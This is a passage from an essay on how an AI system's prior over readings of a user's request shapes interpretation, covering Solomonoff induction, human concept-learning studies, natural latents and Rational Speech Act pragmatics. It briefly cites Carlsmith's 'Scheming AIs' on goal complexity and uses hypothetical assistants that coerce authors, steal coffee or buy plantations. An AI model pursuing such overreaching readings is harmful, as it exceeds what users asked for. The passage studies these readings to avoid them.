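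Under Kolmogorov's estimate, some comparisons would still hold in every reasonable language. If interpreters between these languages take about 300 bits, changing languages can't reverse a gap of more than 600. In the earlier table of invented lengths, the plan to copy a story took 400 bits and the plan to coerce an author took 3,000, so coercion would be longer in all of them. The phrase "without hurting anyone" added only 20 bits to a goal, which is too few to guarantee the same order in every language.

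However, those plan lengths came from a language with ready-made commands. If a command calls a language model, as in the 100-bit plan for writing a new story, the interpreter has to contain that model, which takes billions of bits. Kolmogorov's estimate is plausible for bare programming languages, but plans for everyday requests are short only in languages with a great deal built in.

There is a little experimental evidence that minimal languages agree on which strings are simple. Delahaye and Zenil ran all 4,096 Turing machines of one very small type, and all 256 of the simplest cellular automata, which update a row of cells by a fixed local rule. They counted how often each three-digit binary string appeared in the output. Among the Turing machines, 000 and 111 each accounted for about 44 per cent, while 001 and 110 each accounted for 0.3 per cent. The cellular automata gave a somewhat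 different order, but the two orders matched perfectly once they grouped each string with its reversal and with the string formed by swapping its 0s and 1s.

The match is encouraging but weak, because three-digit strings form only three such groups, and two random orderings of three groups agree one time in six. The researchers refer to a similar comparison for four-digit strings, but these are still very different from descriptions of plans. They also chose two kinds of machine that people already regard as simple, so the experiment can't show that simplicity is independent of people's choices.

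### Waiting for more data

The standard defence of the Solomonoff prior against the problem of language is that predictions converge as data accumulate, whichever universal machine is chosen. Neth calls this the *convergence reply* and derives it from the invariance theorem, which implies that the prior for one machine is never smaller than the prior for another by more than a fixed factor. Any event with positive probability under one prior therefore has positive probability under the other. A result from Bayesian statistics then shows that, with probability one, the largest disagreement between the two priors' predictions shrinks towards zero.

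How long this takes depends on the constant. Özkural cites a bound by Solomonoff, under which the expected squared errors of all the predictions add up to less than −½ ln w, where w is the prior weight of the process that generates the data. Each additional bit in the shortest description of that process roughly halves w and raises the bound by about 0.35. A language that adds 300 bits therefore raises it by about 104, enough to allow a hundred predictions that are confident and completely wrong. This hardly matters over millions of predictions, but an assistant interpreting a single request makes only one.

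In the coffee example, a single request is too little evidence to override the choice of language. Suppose the words "Get me a coffee" are a thousand times more likely from someone who wants a cup than from someone who wants a plantation, which is about 10 bits of evidence. In language A, the request raises the odds for the cup from a million to one to about a billion to one. In language B, it lowers the odds for the plantation from a trillion to one to about a billion to one. An assistant using A would therefore get a cup and an assistant using B would buy a plantation, each almost certain it had understood the request. The assistant using B would need four independent pieces of evidence this strong, including the request itself, to reach even odds.

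When readings differ only in the means, the words may give no evidence for one over the other. A person who wants a cup from the pot and a person who would accept a cup snatched from a stranger can both say "Get me a coffee". The words are about equally likely under either reading, so the choice depends on the prior, which the reference language determines.

An assistant has far more to go on than one sentence, because its training gives it a large body of background knowledge. Conditioning on that knowledge reduces the influence of the starting language. But data shift weight only between hypotheses that make different predictions about those data, so a thousand harmless stories don't count against a rule that starts producing harmful ones at the thousand-and-first. Neth, citing the philosopher Adam Elga, likewise notes that agreement in the long run doesn't remove subjectivity in the short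 run.

Neth's main objection applies even with unlimited data. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so anyone who wants to use it needs a computable approximation. He proves that these approximations need not converge, using an argument taken from the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

Every computable method of predicting binary digits has at least one computable pattern that it can't learn. One such pattern is a sequence that starts with 0, where each later digit is 1 if the method gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The method never gives any of these later digits a probability above one half, so it assigns the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Yet a short program can generate the sequence by running the method and applying this rule.

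Different methods can fail on different patterns. A method that treats every digit as a fair coin flip gives 1 a probability of exactly one half, so the construction produces an endless row of zeros. After a million zeros, this method still gives another zero a 50 per cent chance, while a method that assigned zeros a probability of 1 from the start gives it 100 per cent. Neither is a good approximation to the Solomonoff prior, but they show that two computable methods can be given the same data for ever and still produce different predictions.

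This creates a dilemma for defenders of the prior. If they appeal to convergence to answer the worry about language, they need the exact prior, which nobody can compute. Switching to computable approximations loses the guarantee of convergence. Requiring all approximations to rule out the same patterns would restore the guarantee, but it would also build in assumptions about the world, which the prior was meant to avoid.

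One possible reply is that an agent's real beliefs follow the exact prior, and that it uses approximations only to calculate and report them. Neth doubts that any physical agent could hold beliefs that no program can compute.

Neth shows that disagreement can persist, but doesn't show that it usually will. Putnam's sequence is built to defeat one particular method, and ordinary users don't choose their requests to do that. For a designer, the shortage of data matters more than the dilemma, because even if every approximation were certain to converge eventually, the model would have to act on the request for coffee before then.

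### A language that carries knowledge

Solomonoff thought that the subjectivity introduced by the choice of machine was a desirable and necessary feature of algorithmic probability, because that choice is where a reasoner's existing knowledge enters the calculation. Özkural reports that Solomonoff found an objective universal device but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. Özkural largely accepts Solomonoff's view. He wants the universe as the reference machine, but adds a memory bank of prior information because practical problems would otherwise be infeasible.

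Muhlstein reaches a similar position after rejecting universal simplicity. He argues that learners rarely start from nothing, because they inherit beliefs shaped by earlier learning. People's sense of what is simple is therefore fairly stable and useful, but because it comes from experience, it can't independently justify what they learn from experience.

In the earlier water example, the reading "any moisture at all" needs a codeword of 6.64 bits in the kitchen but only 0.32 bits in the biochemistry laboratory. A language suited to the laboratory has a short expression for moisture because chemists have had reason to ask about it. A designer could reasonably choose that language, but would be relying on facts about chemists that can't be learned by counting bits.

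Solomonoff's view also makes it easier for designers to hide their own intuitions in the choice of language. A designer who dislikes kidnapping can give it a long codeword and call the result a reference language. To avoid this, the designer has to choose the language before seeing the request and use the same language for every other request.

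## Human language and concepts as the reference language

A designer who wants to keep personal hunches out of the reference language could use human language and concepts. People who make requests already share a vocabulary and concepts, and the things they usually want might have short descriptions in those terms. The crudest version is to write each interpretation of an instruction in English and count the words.

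### Short words for complicated things

The forum post *Occam’s Razor, Complexity of Verbal Descriptions, and Core Concepts* compares two explanations for why a ship sank. "A storm destroyed it" takes four words, while blaming a green scaly sea-dragon with three horns takes nine. But people who constantly met such dragons and rarely saw storms might call the dragon a "blick", and would need a long clause about rain, wind and electrical discharges to describe a storm. Word counts therefore depend on what speakers have had reason to talk about. According to the post, they are still a sensible guide in everyday matters, because people's beliefs about everyday life are mostly accurate.

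The guide fails when a familiar word stands for something complicated. A reader of the post gave the example "God did it", which can explain fossils, rainbows and falling objects in three words, though the concept of God is complicated. Another reader instead blamed the word "it", which stands for everything that needs explaining. Word counts also fail for requests, since "write a new story" has four words while "copy a story" and "kidnap an author" have three each.

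The post also raises the question of whether designers should give an AI a core vocabulary, such as the linguist Morris Swadesh's list of basic words. One reader objected that Swadesh wanted words that keep their meanings for centuries, so that linguists could compare related languages. Another pointed out that the list includes "good", "bad" and "because". Defining "good" for a machine would be about as hard as making the machine safe.

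### Measuring length given what is already known

Counting the whole concept towards an instruction's complexity causes the opposite problem. A program that specified coffee from scratch would have to describe a plant, a drink and probably a lot of chemistry, yet coffee is easy to ask for. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes two ways to account for background knowledge, y.

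One way is to give y to the program as extra input, so that a hypothesis ν has the conditional complexity K(ν|y) instead of K(ν). The extra input lengthens the shortest description by at most a small constant, because a program can ignore it. The other way is to put y in front of the observations x and predict how the combined sequence yx continues. They suggest using conditional complexity when y is a partial theory and the combined sequence when y consists of earlier observations, but regard the two methods as nearly equivalent in theory.

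One example is a sequence that repeats a single image with a complexity of about a million bits. Before a Solomonoff predictor sees the first copy, the theoretical limit on its errors is also about a million. After one copy, a tiny program can describe the rest by repeating what came before, so the limit falls to almost nothing. Similarly, an assistant with an encyclopedia as background can refer to coffee without describing it.

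The choice of universal machine could still greatly affect predictions even if y contained all scientific knowledge, though Rathmanner and Hutter say it would hardly matter. A machine like the one with the prinx command, which reverses its output after a set point, could have that point at the end of y. If y has ten trillion characters, specifying its end takes only about 43 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number stops. The machine would fit everything in y and go wrong on the next request. It might even pass the test of naturalness that Rathmanner and Hutter propose, which requires a short interpreter for the machine on an agreed reference machine, though they admit that nobody has agreed on one.

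Background knowledge also shortens the descriptions of harmful readings. Joe Carlsmith makes a related calculation in *Scheming AIs*, about how many extra parameters a model needs to pursue one goal instead of another. A model with 2^50 concepts can give each one a 50-bit label. Pointing to "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty, then takes no more bits than pointing to "pleasure", even if wabi-sabi is the more complicated concept. A harmful concept such as kidnapping also gets a 50-bit label. To make some labels shorter than others, a designer needs a reason to order the concepts one way rather than another.

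### A language model as the code

Frequency of use is one possible reason, and a language model provides a computable version of it. The text the model learned from is the background knowledge, and the earlier rule of −log₂ P bits converts the model's probabilities into code lengths. Suppose the model gives the three tokens in a description of a reading probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. The description then has a probability of 1/64 and a code length of 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 bits. Arithmetic coding, an encoding method, can get within about two bits of this total. The sender and receiver both need a copy of the model, so the model is the reference language and its billions of parameters don't count towards the length.

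A reading can have several descriptions. If the model assigns probability 1/64 each to "a cup of coffee" and "a mug of coffee", and 1/32 to "one coffee", their total probability is 1/16, or 4 bits. Using only the shortest description would give 5 bits, and would penalise readings that have many descriptions. Summing is better, though in practice nobody can list every description.

This measure looks like a large improvement on counting words. A program can compute it, no designer has to judge each case, and a coffee plantation should get a shorter description at a commodities firm than in a kitchen. But there is an objection to calling it a measure of simplicity:

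1. The conversion from probabilities to code lengths works for any distribution over readings.
2. In the resulting code, the most probable reading always has the shortest description.
3. If a model's probabilities supply the code, "choose the simplest reading" therefore means "choose the reading to which the model gives the highest probability".
4. This is true of every model, good or bad. If a model gave kidnapping an author a probability of 1/2, the kidnapping would have a one-bit description and would count as simple.

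Calling the model's preferred reading "simplest" therefore doesn't explain why it deserves to be preferred. Carlsmith calls this usage "trivial simplicity" and illustrates it with a murder in a town of a thousand equally likely suspects. If half are men, it takes one bit of evidence to establish that the murderer is a man. If eight are men with brown hair and a dog, it takes about seven bits to establish that the murderer is one of those eight. Calling the first hypothesis simpler would only restate that it has a higher prior.

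Occam's razor is the bolder claim that hypotheses which are simple, by some independent notion of simplicity, are more likely to be true. Carlsmith thinks people who take the razor for granted easily confuse it with the weaker claim. He also does not assume that simplicity is an objective quantity which different measures all track imperfectly, although he has the impression that the measures often agree.

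A code can become informative again if it is derived independently of the judgements it is meant to predict. For example, researchers could take code lengths from a language model that was not trained on a set of requests, use them to rank the possible readings of each request, and then ask the speakers what they meant. The ranking could turn out to be wrong, so this would test the code. But success would be evidence that text is a good record of what people want, and calling the top-ranked readings "simple" would add little. Experiments on which rules people find easy to learn offer a more independent starting point.

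### Fitting the language to human judgements

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman measured rules built from "and", "or" and "not" by how many times each rule's shortest formula mentions a feature. "Red and square, or red and not square" shortens to "red", so its length is 1. "Red and square, or not red and not square" has no shorter equivalent, so its length is 4.

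The measure explained a 1961 result by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins about objects with three yes-or-no features. There are eight such objects, and rules that select four of them fall into six logical types. People learned the first type most easily, followed by the second, then the next three, which were about equally difficult, and finally the sixth. Feldman's lengths for the six types, in the same order, are 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10.

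Feldman's new experiments extended the test to 41 types of rule in six families, with 215 participants. They saw drawings of amoebas that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. They studied a screen that sorted the amoebas into members and non-members of a species, then classified every amoeba from memory. Accuracy fell as the shortest formula for the rule grew longer, and it was higher when the smaller group was labelled "examples". Together, the two effects accounted for half of the variation in performance. Feldman attributed the other half to unknown strategies and processing factors.

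Feldman concluded that the difficulty of a concept reflects its intrinsic mathematical complexity instead of a peculiarly human bias. His result doesn't establish this, because the length of a concept's description depends on having "and", "or" and "not" as the basic operations. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, point out that "red or square, but not both" takes four mentions of features in Feldman's language. If the language also has a single operation for "one or the other but not both", it takes two, the same as "red or square". They treat this dependence on the choice of language, a version of Nelson Goodman's grue puzzle, as an experimental tool. If people find "red or square" easier, that is evidence that their mental language lacks the extra operation.

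Their experiment tested 108 concepts on 1,596 people recruited online. Each participant had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. For each set of up to five coloured shapes, they guessed which ones were wudsy and then saw the right answers. There were 25 sets for each concept. The concepts ranged from "blue" to "the same shape as exactly one other blue object".

The researchers then built a Bayesian learner for each candidate language. Each learner had a bias toward rules that were short in its own language, and adjustable settings for noise and fading memory. The researchers tuned the settings on one sequence of examples for each concept and tested the learners on a second sequence. The table gives some of the results for concepts that need only basic logic. Scores closer to zero are better.

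| Language or model | Score on the second sequence | Variation in responses explained |
|---|---|---|
| And, or, not, implies, if and only if | −16,297 | 88% |
| And, or, not | −16,427 | 87% |
| "Not both" as the only operation | −16,816 | 84% |
| The first language, with no preference for short rules | −19,122 | 77% |
| Similarity to earlier examples, with no rules | −23,634 | 55% |

A language whose only operation is "not both" can express every rule that the richer languages can, but it matched human learning less well, so the language that best matches how people learn isn't the one with the fewest operations. The preference for short rules mattered more than the choice of operations. Even with only "not both", a learner that preferred short rules matched people better than a learner with the best set of operations and no such preference.

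Piantadosi and colleagues could not reliably separate the top four languages in the table, and the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. Across the full range of concepts, people's guesses fitted a language that can express "there is another object of the same shape", but did not support the more powerful second-order logic, which can also express general statements about properties.

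These results give a designer a reference language that plausibly reflects human concepts, at least for coloured shapes. The researchers supplied the features and picked the concepts by hand, so the data provide no evidence about concepts such as coffee or kidnapping. In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on Feldman's experiments, Chater (2000) also asked how far a result from such a restricted domain would generalise.

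A more flexible method is to write the hypotheses in English. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), a language model proposes rules that might explain some examples, and Bayes' rule then weighs them using a prior and a likelihood. Suppose the examples are 1, 4, 16 and 64, drawn at random from the numbers up to 100 that follow some rule. "Powers of four" covers four numbers and "square numbers" covers ten, so the examples are (10/4)⁴, or about 39, times as likely under "powers of four". The rule "1, 4, 16, 64 or 37" covers five numbers, so its likelihood is about 41 per cent of that of "powers of four" and sixteen times that of "square numbers". Rejecting this rule therefore depends on giving it a low prior probability.

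The method can tune this prior to people's judgements. The paper tests the model on data from two concept-learning experiments and reports that it captures fine differences in people's uncertainty and how they learn as the examples increase from a few to dozens. A similar procedure could work for requests, using people's choices between readings as the data. Testing the fitted prior on a different kind of request would help show whether it explained anything. A prior tuned on requests for coffee could fail on requests for stories, while checking it on the same coffee requests would mostly repeat what people had already said.

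English descriptions also bring back some of the ambiguity they are supposed to resolve. Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants to say what "wudsy" meant. Some were learning "the unique tallest" and others "one of the tallest", which allows ties, but people in both groups wrote "tallest".

### Brevity or ease of processing

*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that people prefer what their minds process easily, rather than brevity as such, and that what is easy to process often differs from what is formally simple. For example, a shape and its mirror image take more operations to describe than a shape and a plain copy, because the mirror image has to be flipped as well as moved. Yet people notice the symmetry more easily than the repetition.

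People can also learn an operation easily in one domain and fail to learn it in another. Seven-month-old babies pick up the pattern in "dubaba", where the last syllable repeats, and recognise it in new syllables. But adults failed to learn an equivalent pattern over parts of speech, such as noun-noun-verb ("town, leg, choose"), even though they could tell nouns from verbs and learn other sequences of them. The repetition rule is the same in both cases, so its length can't explain the difference.

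This evidence makes it hard to extend Feldman's conclusion about intrinsic complexity beyond the logical rules he tested. It is a weaker objection to a fitted language, which could include mirror symmetry as a basic operation and give repetition a longer code among nouns than among syllables. Endress accepts that researchers can infer the mind's basic operations from what people find easy. But a language with a separate code length for every operation in every domain would be a long catalogue of human psychology, and it would lose much of the appeal of a single measure of simplicity.

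Endress is less convincing about experiments in which people do seem to choose simple explanations. In one, participants explaining a space alien's two symptoms overwhelmingly preferred a single disease that caused both over two separate diseases. Endress suggests that a single cause is easier to hold in memory. That may be right, but a preference for fewer causes predicts the same choice.

In another experiment, participants sorted spotted animals into "velmos", which had three possible spot counts, and "zorgits". The more spot counts a zorgit could have, the less often people chose "zorgit". Endress suggests this is because a hundred possibilities are hard to picture, but Bayes' rule is a simpler explanation. If each species' possible spot counts are equally likely, a count that both can have is about 33 times as probable for a velmo as for a zorgit with a hundred possibilities.

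Whichever explanation is right, an assistant needs a model of what people find easy to process, because its own computing effort is a poor substitute. Endress notes that division is easy for computers and hard for people, while people rotate objects in their heads with little effort and computers need a lot of processing power to do it. A plan that takes a computer very little processing may therefore never occur to the person asking.

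People also make quite elaborate inferences when a conversation calls for them. Endress borrows an example from the linguistic theorists Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, in which someone offers coffee and hears, "Coffee will keep me awake." Taken literally, the reply doesn't answer the question. The listener can only work out that the answer is no by assuming that the other person wants to sleep.

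### Concepts that any learner might share

Fitted languages record how people happen to think. Some philosophers and researchers have hoped to find concepts that are natural for any learner. David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties mark real similarities between things and others don't. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things do not. On his view, the perfectly natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are more natural the more simply they can be defined in terms of these.

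Lewis also applied the idea to interpretation. When several meanings fit the way people use a word, the more natural one is the better candidate for the correct meaning. This amounts to a prior over meanings, which would rule out interpreting an instruction as "write a story for the first thousand requests, then coerce an author".

Lewis's ranking works badly for everyday things like coffee. A definition of a cup of coffee in terms of mass and charge would be immensely long, while hydrogen has a fairly short one. By this standard hydrogen is the more natural thing to want, although people are far more likely to ask for coffee. The ranking might exclude grue-like readings, but it can't be used to choose between two ordinary ones.

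John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, look for natural concepts at the everyday scale. Their paper *Natural Latents* (2025) concerns *latent variables*, which are quantities that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. The strength of a cup of coffee is one. Call the taste of the first sip X₁, the taste of the second X₂, and the strength Λ. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

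- **Mediation.** Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Someone who knows the strength learns nothing more about the second sip from the first.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone. Either sip reveals the strength.

Suppose that two learners, Alice and Bob, agree on the probability of every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, but explain these probabilities with different latent variables. By the theorem, if Alice's variable is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's is a function of Bob's, so anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of Alice's.

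The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. By redundancy, Alice can calculate her variable from either X₁ or X₂, and the two results always agree. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once Bob's variable is known, so the two results are too. Independent quantities that always agree can't vary, so Bob's variable determines Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell show that an approximate version holds when the conditions are only approximately true, as they would be for real sips of coffee. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation.

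This is a better argument for shared concepts than an appeal to intuition, because it gives conditions under which two very different learners must be able to translate a concept. Its main limitation is that it assumes Alice and Bob already make the same predictions, while the choice of reference language causes problems precisely when predictions differ. The theorem can't show, for example, whether people who expect the next emerald to be green have a better language than people who expect it to be grue.

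The theorem also doesn't determine how long the translation is, or give one natural concept more weight than another. A cup of coffee and a coffee plantation could both be natural in this sense. An assistant and its user might agree perfectly on what cups and plantations are, but the assistant would still need some other reason to bring the cup when the user asks for coffee.

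## Context and the speaker's choice of words

Someone who wanted a coffee plantation would probably have said "plantation". That is a reason to bring a cup when the user asks for coffee, whether or not a cup has a shorter description than a plantation. In Bayes' rule, this reason belongs in the likelihood. The likelihoods in the earlier examples were invented, but *pragmatics*, the study of how context and the speaker's choice of words convey more than the literal meaning, offers ways to work them out.

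### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that listeners can recover unstated meanings because they assume that speakers are cooperating. His *cooperative principle* asks each person to contribute what the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He filled it in with four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
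- Quality: don't say what you believe is false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

In one of Grice's examples, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be useless if the garage were shut, so the driver concludes that it is probably open. Grice called a meaning conveyed in this way an *implicature*. He thought that similar expectations govern practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to pass four, not two or six.

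By the maxim of quantity, a listener can infer from the instruction "Delete some of the files" that the user wants to keep some of them. A user who wanted every file gone could have said "all", which is just as short and more informative.

The second half of the same maxim explains why people leave limits unspoken. Adding "without hurting anyone" to a goal made it about a million times less probable under the description-length prior. On Grice's account, a cooperative speaker leaves the phrase out because the listener already knows the limit applies, so its absence is not evidence that the speaker would accept harm.

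Grice's maxims don't assign numbers to readings, and they can conflict. "Delete some of the files" is brief, but it doesn't identify the files. The user may have left this out because any files will do, or because it seemed obvious which ones they meant.

### Relevance and effort

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson replaced Grice's maxims with a single trade-off in *Relevance* (1986). An utterance's relevance to a listener rises with the number of worthwhile conclusions it leads to and falls with the effort needed to reach them. By addressing someone, a speaker implies that the utterance will be worth the effort of understanding it. The listener can then consider readings in the order they come to mind and stop at the first one that is relevant enough.

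In the kitchen example, when someone asks about water in the refrigerator, the listener first thinks of something to drink. Answering the question in that sense would be useful, so the listener stops there and never considers the water in the eggplant. This fits Chapman's observation that people mostly hear one meaning without sorting through alternatives.

Processing effort has the same role here as description length had in the Solomonoff prior, since readings that take less effort come first. But effort changes with what the listener has just seen, heard or done. A chemist may think of moisture straight away, even though no one has chosen a reference language for chemists.

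The theory is less precise as a result. Sperber and Wilson treated effort and benefit as things people compare roughly, so the theory doesn't give each reading a number. A designer who wanted numbers would have to measure human effort because, as Endress noted, different things are easy for computers and for people.

### The Rational Speech Act model

The *Rational Speech Act (RSA) model* turns Grice's reasoning into probabilities. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published the basic version in 2012. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out in three steps, which look like this for a reading r and words u:

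L₀(r | u) ∝ P(r) × T(u, r)

S₁(u | r) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(r | u) − C(u)))

L₁(r | u) ∝ P(r) × S₁(u | r)

L₀ is a literal listener, who only rules out readings that don't fit the words. P(r) is the prior probability of reading r. For an instruction u, T(u, r) is 1 if carrying out r would comply with the literal meaning of u, and 0 otherwise.

S₁ is a speaker who prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right reading. C(u) is the cost of the words, such as their length. The rationality parameter α controls how consistently the speaker picks the best words.

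L₁ is a pragmatic listener, who applies Bayes' rule with the speaker's probabilities as the likelihood.

Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula reflects three of Grice's maxims. If the literal listener starts with equal priors, the formula is a product of three factors. The first, T(u, r), excludes words that don't fit the reading, as the maxim of quality requires. The second is one over the number of readings the words fit, raised to the power α. It favours informative words, in line with the maxim of quantity. The third, exp(−αC(u)), favours words that take little effort, as measured by C(u), in line with the maxim of manner. No factor corresponds to the maxim of relation.

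Suppose "Delete some of the files" has two readings, "not all" and "every file", and that the speaker could have said either "some" or "all". Literally, "some" fits both readings, since someone who has deleted every file has deleted some of them. "All" fits only "every file". With equal priors, no costs and an α of 1, the first two steps give these probabilities:

| Step | "Some" | "All" |
|---|---|---|
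| Literal listener assigns to "not all" | 1/2 | 0 |
| Literal listener assigns to "every file" | 1/2 | 1 |
| Speaker who means "not all" says this | 1 | 0 |
| Speaker who means "every file" says this | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last row follows from the column entries for "every file". With these settings, the speaker uses each word in proportion to its chance of leading the literal listener to the right reading. That chance is 1/2 for "some" and 1 for "all", so the speaker says "all" twice as often as "some".

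The pragmatic listener assumes that a speaker who means "not all" is three times as likely to say "some" as a speaker who means "all". If the two meanings have equal priors, the listener who hears "some" assigns "not all" a probability of 0.75.

Now suppose the folder contains temporary files and people who mention it nearly always want it emptied, so "every file" has a prior of 0.9. The literal listener who hears "some" now gives "every file" a probability of 0.9. A speaker who means "every file" therefore says "some" with probability 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for "not all" and 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.43 for "every file", so the posterior for "not all" is about 0.19.

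The word "some" still raised the probability of "not all" from 0.10 to 0.19. Scontras and colleagues recommend separating this change from the final probability, because a listener can notice an implicature and still think it is probably false.

The instruction and the reasoning about the speaker are the same, but the change in the prior has shifted the probable meaning from "not all" to "every file". The RSA model uses a prior but doesn't supply one. Frank and Goodman measured theirs in an experiment with three coloured shapes. They told participants that someone had used an unknown word to refer to one of the shapes, and asked which one it was. A designer could similarly tell people that a user had sent an unreadable message about a folder, and ask what the user most likely wanted.

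### What else the modeller has to choose

The equations leave other choices open besides the prior. The table shows how these choices change the probability of "not all" after the listener hears "some".

| Version of the example | Equal priors | Prior of 0.9 on "every file" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Literal listener ignores the prior | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| α of 4 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| α of 4, and literal listener ignores the prior | 0.94 | 0.65 |
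| Speaker could also say "some but not all", at no cost | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| As in the row above, with a cost that halves the phrase's weight | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Speaker only wants to answer "Should I delete anything?" | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A higher α makes the speaker less likely to say "some" when "all" would be clearer. Scontras and colleagues admit that nothing outside the model determines α as word length might determine costs. Most published models use values between 0 and 20. In the right-hand column, increasing α from 1 to 4 makes "not all" the more probable reading only if the literal listener ignores the prior.

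The choice of alternatives matters even more. If the speaker can also say "some but not all" without penalty, the implicature disappears when the priors are equal, because each reading then has one clearer description that the speaker did not use.

With the unequal priors, hearing "some" makes the listener more confident that the user wants every file deleted. A speaker who wanted to keep some files would use the explicit phrase, knowing that the literal listener expects the folder to be emptied, while a speaker who wanted it emptied could rely on that expectation and say "some". Cremers, Wilcox and Spector (2022), in *Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework*, call such predictions *anti-exhaustive*. They point out that earlier studies often missed them because their models left out the explicit phrase, which is equivalent to giving that phrase an infinite cost.

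The last row of the table concerns the *question under discussion*, which is the question the speaker is trying to answer. If an assistant has just asked whether to delete anything, "some" and "all" both mean yes, so the choice between them is uninformative and the listener has to rely on the prior. Modellers use the question under discussion to bring relevance back into the formula. It also explains exaggeration. Someone who claims to have paid a million dollars for a coffee is usually answering the question of how they feel about the price.

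Modellers can add further assumptions about the speaker. A user who hasn't looked inside the folder may say "some" without considering whether all the files could go. A polite user may say it to make the request sound smaller. Both possibilities weaken the inference to "not all", and modellers have to estimate by how much.

In many requests, the alternative wordings don't help to separate the readings. Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, give the example of a cook who asks a helper to pass the knife, which could be a butter, bread or steak knife. The cook could have named any of the three. If the names are equally easy to say, the choice of "the knife" doesn't make any one of them more likely, and the helper has to look at what is on the chopping board.

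The same is true of limits that the speaker leaves out. Suppose a listener is already 99.9 per cent sure that a request for coffee doesn't permit stealing it. Adding "without stealing it" would raise that certainty by a tenth of a percentage point, which is hardly worth the extra words. The RSA model can therefore explain why a considerate person wouldn't mention theft, but the assistant still needs a prior that rules out theft.

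### How far people rely on priors

Sentences with "because" provide a fairly direct test of Bayes' rule. "The grass is wet because it rained last night" gives a cause. In "It rained last night because the grass is wet", the wet grass makes more sense as the speaker's evidence that it rained. In *Good explanations fit prior knowledge*, Hartshorne, Gerstenberg and Goodman wrote 32 such sentences. They asked 71 people to rate how likely each meaning was to be true, and another 72 to judge which meaning each sentence had.

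The researchers used the first group's ratings as priors and fitted a single pair of likelihoods to all the sentences. The predictions correlated closely with the second group's judgements (r = .84). The fitted likelihoods favoured the causal reading by 85 to 15, so the evidence reading was more probable only when its prior was nearly six times that of the causal reading.

They then put "I think" in front of each sentence, which made the evidence reading much more common. The old priors, combined with new likelihoods of 13 to 87, again predicted the judgements well (r = .78). Refitting the likelihoods makes this a weaker test of how often people choose each reading overall, but it doesn't explain why the predictions tracked differences between sentences, because every sentence in a set had the same likelihoods.

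The priors in this study were probabilities that a statement was true. Requests aren't true or false, so the equivalent for an assistant is a *goal prior*, the probability of each thing the person might want.

Expectations about facts also affect how people interpret negation. "Every vote doesn't count" can mean that no votes count or that not all of them do. *Plausibility guides interpretation* combines experiments, an RSA model and examples from real speech, and finds that listeners tend to choose the reading more likely to be true. On CNN in 2004, a caller complained to Michael Eisner, then head of Disney, that the company had closed its Florida animation studio and moved everything to California. Eisner replied that "everything has not moved to California". Out of context, his reply could mean that nothing had moved, but the caller's remark made that reading implausible.

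The paper also reviews earlier experiments in which children heard "Every horse didn't jump over the fence" about a story where two of three horses jumped. Children aged four to six typically accepted the sentence less than 10 per cent of the time if they had first seen all the horses fail to jump over a barn. Acceptance rose to 50 to 60 per cent when every horse had already jumped over a log. The paper attributes the increase to a stronger expectation that horses succeed. The earlier success may also have changed the question under discussion to whether all the horses would succeed again, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of that expectation.

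An instruction can have the same ambiguity. "All the backups don't need to be kept" might permit an assistant to delete every backup or only some of them.

World knowledge influences how people interpret ambiguous sentences but doesn't fully determine it. *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) tested Turkish sentences in which a phrase could attach to either a higher or a lower part of the sentence's structure. Participants chose the higher attachment 26.3 per cent of the time when world knowledge favoured the lower one, and 65.2 per cent when it favoured the higher one. More than a third of the choices in the second condition therefore went against plausibility, although choices overall correlated closely with independent plausibility ratings (a rank correlation of .85).

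Priors seem to matter less when the speaker has passed over an obvious alternative. In a 2015 study, Judith Degen and colleagues told people that someone had thrown 15 marbles into a pool and that an observer had said, "Some of the marbles sank." Almost everyone expects all marbles to sink, yet participants still concluded that some had floated. The basic RSA model, with "some" and "all" as alternatives, gives "not all" a probability of only 0.02 if the prior on "all" is 0.99.

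Degen and colleagues proposed that a surprising remark makes listeners revise their knowledge of the world. They might suspect, for example, that the marbles or the pool are unusual. In the example of the files, suppose the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the usual 0.9 prior applies and a 50% chance that both readings are equally likely. The RSA calculation then gives "not all" a probability of about 0.50 instead of 0.19. This is closer to how people behave, but the modeller has to choose another number.

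Cremers and colleagues tested the RSA model's predictions with a story about a woman called Alex ordering lunch. They varied the price of a sandwich-and-soup deal to change how likely people thought she was to have both. Participants estimated the chance that Alex had bought soup if she had bought the sandwich. They estimated it again after learning that she had answered "The sandwich" when asked what she had ordered.

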